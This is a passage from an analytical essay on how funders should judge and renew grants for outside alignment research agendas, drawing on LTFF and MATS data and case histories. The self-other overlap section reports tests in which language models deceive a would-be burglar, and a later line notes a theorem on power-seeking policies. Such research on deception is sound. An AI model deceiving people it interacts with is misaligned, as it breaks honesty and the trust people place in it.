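Renewal panels tend to be hard on risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth. They measured risk in four ways:

| Sign of risk | Drop in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Extremely good or bad results | 9.5 percentage points |
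| Disrupting earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| Moving away from the investigator's previous research | 6.9 points |
| Studying something unlike the rest of the field | 4.0 points |

Novel work, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. The researchers inferred risk from what the first grant cycle produced, so part of the penalty for risk may be a fair response to failure. But patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, which suggests that the panels may have been too strict with risky work. In a revised summary, Azoulay and Greenblatt add that the penalty was larger for new investigators. Most people with outside agendas are new to alignment and have just moved away from their previous research, so a funder that copies ordinary renewal panels may penalise them on both counts.

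A missed milestone should lower the funder's confidence in an agenda, but it shouldn't decide renewal on its own. In the staged example, an agenda that passed the pilot has a 14% chance of being good. Suppose it then misses its next milestone, as 50% of good agendas and 90% of bad ones would. The chance falls to 8.3%, so another $180,000 would cost about $2.2 million per good agenda. That is slightly less than the $2.5 million it costs to find and fund a new one, so the funder should renew, as long as continuing a good agenda is worth as much as starting one. If only 20% of good agendas would miss the milestone, the chance falls to 3.5% and the cost rises to $5.1 million, so the funder should stop. It therefore helps to estimate how often a good project would miss a milestone when setting it.

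The funder should also say at the start what it will want to see, as Open Philanthropy did in outline for MIRI in 2016. A short renewal file could contain:

- the original milestones, any changes to them, and the date and reason for each change
- the best single result, with a machine-checked proof if it is a theorem
- something the researcher believed at the start and has since abandoned, and why
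- the names of people outside the project who have used the work, and what they used it for
- the next milestone and an updated condition for giving up.

The most useful item in a renewal review may be a belief the theorist has abandoned, because a theorist with a working feedback loop should have several to choose from. If a theory has not changed at all in two years, the theorist has either been very lucky or has not tested it.

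A specialist in the theorist's original field should review the file for progress, and an alignment researcher who did not recommend the first grant should review it for relevance. The original grantmaker should answer their questions but leave the scoring to them, because refusing the renewal would make the grantmaker's first decision look like a mistake. As with a first review, the applicant should be able to reply before the funder decides. To keep renewals from crowding out newcomers, the readers could score two or three new applications at the same time.

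If a funder decides not to renew a grant, the money should not stop at once. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave investigators it did not renew two years of phase-down funding, whereas NIH money simply ran out. A small alignment fund could hardly afford two years, but six months would let a theorist write up the results and look for a job. If the $180,000 in the staged example covers two years, six more months would cost $45,000. Paying that for each of the 4.9 bad agendas that passed the pilot would raise the cost per good agenda from $2.5 million to $2.8 million. In return, the funder would get a final report on what failed, which could stop someone else from spending two years on the same idea.

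A funder that declines to renew a grant should explain in writing whether the theory failed, the researcher struggled or the funder's priorities changed. Otherwise the next funder the researcher approaches might assume that the researcher struggled. A theorist who promptly reports meeting the agreed condition for giving up has done what the funder asked and deserves a recommendation for the next project.

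## Which signals went with productive work

A funder can learn from a renewal file how one theorist has done, but to choose better among new applicants, the funder also needs to know what productive researchers had in common before they were funded. Two reviews of past grantees and fellows offer some evidence, and the histories of a few well-known agendas add a little more.

### How 23 early grants turned out

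In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked what had become of the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere worked quickly, searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, consulting few other people, and judging whether the grant had achieved its purpose. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Total funding | Average grant |
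|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30–40%, which he found a little disappointing but perhaps right for hits-based giving. The rate in the table is slightly higher, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they made up 41% of the money. Six grants beat expectations and six fell short. But the table doesn't distinguish a grant that did a hundred times better than expected from one that did slightly better, so it can't show whether the fund found any big hits.

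The six grants with very little information were the largest on average. Counting all six as successes gives a success rate of 74%. Sempere first took a missing web presence as a sign of failure, then followed up some cases and found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Deconfusion research often produces work like this, so a quick search will tend to underrate it.

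People who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which is the most useful finding for a funder. Sempere suggests that people often pursue a direction unpaid, show that they can do it, and get paid later. That path favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Experience with the proposed work is also different from seniority, because a physicist with thirty years of publications may never have tried to apply physics to alignment.

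When readers asked which grants had gone best, Sempere replied that individual researchers had mostly done well, and that those who had not done well seemed to have had vaguer plans. He cautioned that he might be remembering a plan as vague because he knew the project had failed, a caution that applies to most reviews of this kind.

Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, to spare grantees embarrassment, so nobody else can repeat his count of the results. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. By then, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) had given him $41,337 for research on forecasting and philanthropy.

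### What applications told MATS

The unsigned 2026 analysis of selection at MATS has more data, and it is almost certainly internal work. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (2026) mentions that someone called Sanyu re-scored old applications, and MATS's staff page lists Sanyu as the person who runs its application process.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. The features include education, a coding test and counts of the skills on each applicant's CV. For the two later cohorts they also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The summary says these features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its own table gives higher figures for two of the three cohorts:

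| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | About 9% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | About 14% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | About 17% |

The last column is needed because a statistical model with many features and few people will always fit some of the noise. It assumes five features for the first cohort and nine for the others, as the description implies. If so, the first cohort's applications had no value to MATS for predicting later ratings. Applications in the other two cohorts had some predictive value, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

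Among MATS fellows, higher coding test scores did not go with higher ratings from mentors. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports correlations between the two ranging from −0.18 to +0.02. The scores were more closely related to admission, since the accepted applicant had the better score in 70–78% of random pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant.

That doesn't quite show that coding ability is useless, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had another strength to make up for it. As the discussion under *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* points out, a programme that admits only high scorers also has little variation to study. If a score correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top tenth by that score,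 the correlation among those admitted is only about 0.23. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) makes the same caveat about a take-home test. MATS can still conclude that a small difference in coding scores is a poor reason to prefer one strong applicant to another.

MATS calls publication record the most consistent signal in its overview, but it had scores for it in only two of these cohorts. In both, the score was best at predicting whether a fellow would publish again, which MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) calls unsurprising. The most recent of those cohorts had had about six months to publish, and only 13 of its 87 fellows had done so. A theorist who spent two years on a definition would have been counted among the 74 who had not published.

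References are more relevant to outside agendas. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026), fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Fellows with an academic referee from a science other than AI averaged 7.90, compared with 7.18 for those with an academic referee from AI. Only nine people had a referee from another science, which is too few to conclude that physicists and biologists make better fellows. Once MATS allowed for its reviewers' scores, knowing that a fellow had a safety referee did not improve predictions of their rating.

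Human reviewers also did better than a simple automated reading of CVs. Their scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in two cohorts, while a language model's counts of familiar, applied and expert skills explained 5% and 6%, little more than random numbers would. The comparison is unfair to the full automated system, because MATS did not test its richer scores on those cohorts.

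A test of research taste is another promising signal, but there is no data yet on whether it predicts performance. In 2026 some MATS applicants took such a test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that the test predicted which applicants mentors wanted about as well as the main score did, and that the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The test may measure something that CVs miss. But 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as high on average as the best honest group, so a funder should probably run such a test in conversation.

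All these results are based on mentors' ratings, which do not measure research impact. Mentors had helped to choose the fellows, and they tended to give the same person similar marks for research skill, knowledge of AI safety and everything else, which suggests that one general impression shaped all the marks. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) acknowledges that it can observe quality only through such proxies. MATS also designed its most detailed scoring for empirical researchers and does not report theorists' results separately. The histories of individual agendas are more informative about theory, though each is only one case.

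### Logical induction and MIRI's change of course

The logical induction result persuaded Open Philanthropy's enthusiastic reviewer in 2017. It treats beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market. A contract pays $1 if a statement turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

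This one requirement produces both properties that MIRI had struggled to combine. If two statements can't both be true but their prices add up to more than $1, a trader can profit by selling both, so the prices have to be consistent with logic. If the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader can keep profiting by selling that contract, so the prices also have to adjust to patterns. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proved that an algorithm can meet the requirement, although theirs is far too slow to use.

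Funders could see that the mathematicians were capable and the theorem was clear, but most of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that this line of research would matter for real AI. Nine years later, the theorem still stands and has influenced other theorists, but it has not led to a known method for making deployed systems safer. The reviewer seems to have been right about the research's progress, but the advisers who doubted its relevance have so far been closer to right.

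MIRI itself soon moved on to new research directions, which it started in 2017. In 2018 it said it would keep most of its results private by default. Late in 2020 its leaders announced that those directions had largely failed. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $7.7 million earlier that year. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because its leaders thought technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It closed its agent foundations team later that year.

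A conventional panel that gave MIRI less would have saved money that went into directions MIRI later abandoned, but the field might also have lost some of the researchers, several of whom still work on theory. Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, runs the agent foundations programme that received the most of any outside agenda in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Garrabrant later developed a new mathematical account of cause and effect, and the paper Magdalena Wache finished during the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship builds on it. Results like these are reasons to value the researchers, but they don't show that logical induction was relevant to safety.

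MIRI's secrecy also hid the usual signals from outside funders. After 2018 they could see its staff and reputation but little of its new work, so the 2020 announcement was the first clear public evidence that the work was going badly.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

When the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 in November 2020, Oliver Habryka called it the grant he was most excited about that round. He admitted that he did not fully understand her agenda, and he relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising.

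Habryka could judge some of Kosoy's other work directly. She had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum, including critiques of other people's research, and Habryka had learned from some of them. Such writing is a good substitute signal because a grantmaker who can't follow a theorist's mathematics may still be able to tell whether the theorist finds real flaws in ideas the grantmaker understands.

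A few months before the grant, Kosoy and Alexander Appel had introduced infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to each possible description of the world and can go badly wrong if the true description isn't on its list. The true description never will be on the list, because the world is much more complicated than any agent in it. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probabilities and plans for the worst case in each set. For example, if one slot machine pays out 40–60% of the time and another 45–50%, it chooses the second, because the worst case is 45% instead of 40%.

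In 2024 Kosoy proved limits on how much such an agent loses while learning which options have the best guarantees, and in 2025 she and Appel extended the approach to a wider class of decisions. Other funders, including ARIA, have supported the agenda since the 2020 grant.

The references were right that the agenda could produce mathematics. It has become more precise over six years, which crank theories rarely do. It still has little connection to trained networks, and no one has yet shown how to get from a theorem about worst-case guarantees to a safe AI system. This is roughly the progress a funder would expect from a slow foundational programme, though it would disappoint one who wanted evidence of relevance by now.

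### Computational mechanics, from a cold email to Simplex

Computational mechanics is the clearest case of a theory from physics turning into experiments on neural networks, though it began unpromisingly. Adam Shai was an experimental neuroscientist who trained rats. In the AXRP podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), he recalls talking about the theory so much that he "probably sounded like a crazy person". Paul Riechers had a doctorate in the subject. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, wrote to Riechers unprompted to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety.

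Riechers said no, as Shai had to a similar suggestion. The theory is about systems that change over time, whereas a transformer, the standard design for language models, has no internal loop. If a grantmaker had asked the two specialists for a quick opinion then, both would have advised against a grant. They changed their minds after more conversations that included Sarah Marzen, another researcher in the field. Riechers came to see that a transformer still has to keep track of something as it moves through a text.

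The theory predicts what it should keep track of. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. Someone who starts watching midway doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle. After seeing a 1, they should think there is a two-thirds chance that the random digit comes next. If they then see another 1, they know the second one was the random digit, so the next must be 0. The observer's probabilities at each moment are called a belief state. The general rule is

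new belief = ηT / (ηT1)

where η is the old belief written as a row of probabilities and T lists the chances of the machine producing the digit just seen and moving to each of its possible states. Dividing by ηT1, the total probability of that digit, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the machine has three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for some machines the possible beliefs form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of such a machine and found the predicted fractal in a flat slice of its 64-dimensional internal state. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so it wasn't just an artifact of the method.

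In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. They used a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances inside the network, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%.

Both founders had help from alignment programmes by then. Riechers took part in MATS in early 2024 and valued being among people who understood machine learning, which he says had not been his strength. Shai joined PIBBSS through the affiliate programme it had launched that January.

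Later funders had much more evidence to consider. Simplex, the organisation Shai and Riechers founded, cited in its 2024 Manifund proposal a surprising prediction that had come true, a widely read post and a hackathon in which eight teams had worked on its questions. Riechers had more than 15 peer-reviewed articles and had turned down a tenure-track job. The proposal also named three ways the approach might fail: the details of particular architectures might matter too much, real models don't predict optimally, and the method might not scale to large models. At that point Simplex had a seed donation and $30,000 in speculation grants. By August 2025 it was a grantee of the Astera Institute, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025).

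More predictions followed. Simplex (2025) reports predicting what a transformer's internal state should look like partway through its calculation, where the network's design prevents it from fully updating beliefs. The results matched well but not perfectly. Then Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five hidden processes at once. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about 10. Larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly, so lack of space doesn't explain the result.

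These are all small networks trained on artificial data. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for this kind of triangle in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and examined 13 candidate groups of internal features. In five of them, a position in the triangle predicted the model's next words better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed this test. One caption says that a random group did pass, but the table agrees with the main text. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time even if the candidate groups were no more likely to pass.

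Levinson also tried steering the model towards each corner of a triangle to see whether its writing changed as expected. Random groups did about as well as most real ones. Levinson could not run this test on four of the five groups that had passed the prediction test, because another model couldn't reliably match text to the labels for their corners. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and the test is not fully independent because Simplex supported the work.

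Other papers have begun to use the theory. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses it to work out what a network should keep track of, but notes that the theory does not predict how a network will handle sequences it never saw in training. This is a serious gap for safety, because people worry most about how AI systems will behave in new situations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies how transformers represent interacting agents and cites both the 2024 and 2026 results. In 2024 Riechers had named interacting agents as an important topic that Simplex had no time for.

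By the standards set out earlier, computational mechanics has made excellent progress and shown the first hints of relevance, but it has not yet made a deployed model safer.

### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Singular learning theory was also a mature subject before alignment researchers took it up. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over many years to explain statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central formula scores a possible solution by

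free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L is the average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complicated the solution is. Lower is better.

The formula predicts sudden changes during learning. For example, a simple solution might have an error of 0.5001 and λ = 10, and a complicated one an error of 0.5000 and λ = 50. With little data, the simple solution dominates because the complicated one has an extra penalty of 40 log n. Beyond about 6.3 million data points, the complicated solution dominates because its smaller error outweighs that penalty. If dangerous abilities also appear in jumps, a way to measure λ might reveal them as they form.

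Early funders could see that Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne with the right expertise, had already worked with statisticians and machine-learning researchers on a 2020 paper applying the theory to deep learning. They could also read clear introductions on LessWrong by Jesse Hoogland and others. Regrantors on Manifund were among the first to fund the alignment work in 2023, and Hoogland, Murfet, Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden founded Timaeus that autumn. Oldenziel therefore helped start two of the most productive outside agendas, which suggests that people who introduce the right researchers to each other can also be worth funding.

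Researchers around Timaeus moved quickly to experiments. They developed a way to estimate λ and checked it on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which mathematicians can calculate the true value. In 2024 they followed a small language model through training and found that it learned in distinct stages, first common word pairs, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Changes in the estimate helped mark the boundaries between stages.

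Pure mathematicians have also contributed to the agenda. According to PIBBSS, Yevgeny Liokumovich's 2024 project worked out further terms in the free energy formula. But Watanabe's results are about an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers train networks by gradient descent, so the theory may not carry over exactly. It is also unknown whether tracking λ would give useful warning of a dangerous ability in a large model.

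### Self-other overlap and the small grants of 2019

Self-other overlap is an alignment method based on an idea from neuroscience. When people feel empathy, their brains seem to represent another person's experience partly as they would their own. The method trains a language model so that its internal activity is similar whether a text is about the model itself or about someone else. This is meant to make it harder for the model to deceive others, since it would represent them much as it represents itself.

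In December 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, a technology company, reported tests in which a model could mislead a would-be burglar about where a valuable object was. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. These effects are large, but the tests covered a narrow set of scenarios, and a model that has learned to answer these questions honestly might still deceive people in a long task where it has something to gain.

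In 2021 the LTFF had given Carauleanu about $2,500 to write about lessons for alignment from cognition and evolution. That topic is close enough to the method that the grant may have helped develop the idea. But the overlap doesn't show that the grant led to the method, and AE Studio paid for the expensive part of the work. If the grant did contribute, it was very good value, so funders have good reason to ask small grantees three years later what became of their ideas.

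There is much less to compare for the three deconfusion projects of 2019, on safe exploration, perceptual complexity and layered abstractions. Sempere reviewed that round but published no verdict on any of them. They may be among the grants he found very little information about, or among those he left out. A lack of prominent publications would not show that they failed, since MIRI researchers could have used the ideas in conversation, or the grantees could have abandoned them for good reasons. Donors can't tell whether Alex Zhu's confidence was justified.

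Alex Turner's work on impact measures, from the same round, is much easier to trace. Turner tested one measure in simulated environments, then proved in a 2021 conference paper that optimal policies tend to seek power under certain conditions. By 2023 Turner had moved on to steering language models by changing their internal activity. The work habits that had impressed Habryka predicted Turner's later productivity better than the topic did.

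### Comparing the cases

The table shows what a funder could have seen at about the time of an important early grant. Several entries are judgements.

| Agenda | Prior skill in home field | Expert endorsement | Early contact with data | Machine-learning collaborator | Clear writing | Main result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Strong | Mostly sceptical, one enthusiast | None | Little involvement | Clear theorem, but relevance hard to explain | A lasting theorem |
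| Learning-theoretic agenda | Strong | Strong, mainly from theorists | None | Little involvement | Good critiques, difficult agenda | Theorems about learning |
| Computational mechanics | Strong | Initially doubtful, then strong | Within months | Help through MATS | Yes | Confirmed predictions in small networks |
| Singular learning theory | Strong | Several regrantors | Soon after funding | Yes | Yes | Measurements of how networks develop |
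| Self-other overlap | Little public record | Unclear | Years after the first grant | Yes, at AE Studio | A simple idea | Less deception in narrow tests |
| Impact measures | Promising student | Divided | Small simulations | Turner had the skills | Yes | Experiments and a theorem, then a new topic |

The clearest difference is that the first two agendas, which had machine-learning help and early experiments, produced results about trained systems, while the rest produced theorems. This is partly true by definition, because nobody gets results about networks without testing networks. The difference is informative where experiments also improved the theory, as they did in computational mechanics. The first experiments there prompted Shai and Riechers to ask how a transformer could update beliefs at all, and that question led to the next set of predictions.

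The leaders of the first four agendas, all productive, had strong skills in their own fields, but this could be a coincidence. If 80% of all funded theorists have such skills, four picked at random would all have them 41% of the time. Skill may be necessary for productive work and still not help funders choose among applicants who mostly have it.

Endorsements tracked productive work less closely than one might hope. The people best placed to judge whether computational mechanics applied to transformers initially said it did not, and the strong references for Kosoy came mostly from people who already liked mathematical approaches. It helped that the doubters of computational mechanics gave a specific reason, because someone could then answer it and they could change their minds. A funder who hears "no" from a specialist should therefore ask what would have to be true for the answer to be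 "yes".

Clear writing is hard to interpret as a signal, because a good result makes a post easier to write and more likely to be praised. Still, clear explanations drew newcomers to both computational mechanics and singular learning theory, and newcomers did some of the later work.

The signals also appear at different times. In computational mechanics, the first supporters had mainly the people and their idea to judge, while later funders could see the fractal. A fund that requires an experiment before paying would be a good later funder, but someone else would have to make the first grant. For a first grant, the nearest substitute for a completed experiment is whether the applicant can describe one that might contradict the theory and knows somebody who could run it.

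### Survivors, rejected applicants and the effect of money

Most of these agendas are in the table because they are well known. For every group like Simplex, there may have been ten pairs of physicists with equally good records and a friendly machine-learning researcher, but whose early experiment found nothing. Those pairs would have been less likely to start an organisation or appear on a podcast, and so less likely to be in the table.

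Without those failures, nobody can calculate how well a signal predicts success. Suppose 75% of successful agendas had a machine-learning collaborator. The table would look the same whether 25% or 75% of unsuccessful agendas had one too, but having a collaborator triples the odds of success in the first case and doesn't change them in the second.

Surveys have a similar problem. Many of the 123 former participants who answered a MATS (2026) survey reported publications and jobs in AI safety, but MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

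Data on rejected applicants are scarcer still, and no published study seems to have followed up those the LTFF turned down. A fund that has scores from past rounds could compare applicants just above its funding threshold with those just below, who should have been almost equally promising. If the rejected group did as well, either the fund's money made little difference or other funders stepped in, and the fund could ask the applicants which it was.

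Funding also produces some of the output that later looks like evidence of good judgement. Simplex had two people when it applied for funding in 2024. Its 2026 paper lists seven authors from the organisation, and seven people will usually publish more than two people would, even if the theory is no better. Funding can also create signals for the next funder. In the MATS survey, 30 respondents said the programme had strengthened their CV and 21 said it had led to a reference from a mentor. A later funder may treat that CV and reference as independent evidence of talent, though they partly reflect an earlier funder's choice.

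Even the New Zealand lottery described earlier could not show how much of the output was due to the money. With only half a dozen agendas to compare, the best a funder can do is give more weight to what people did before anyone paid them. Examples include Kosoy's critiques, Turner's textbook reviews, and the conversations in which Shai and Riechers, both still in academia, worked out why their first objection was wrong.
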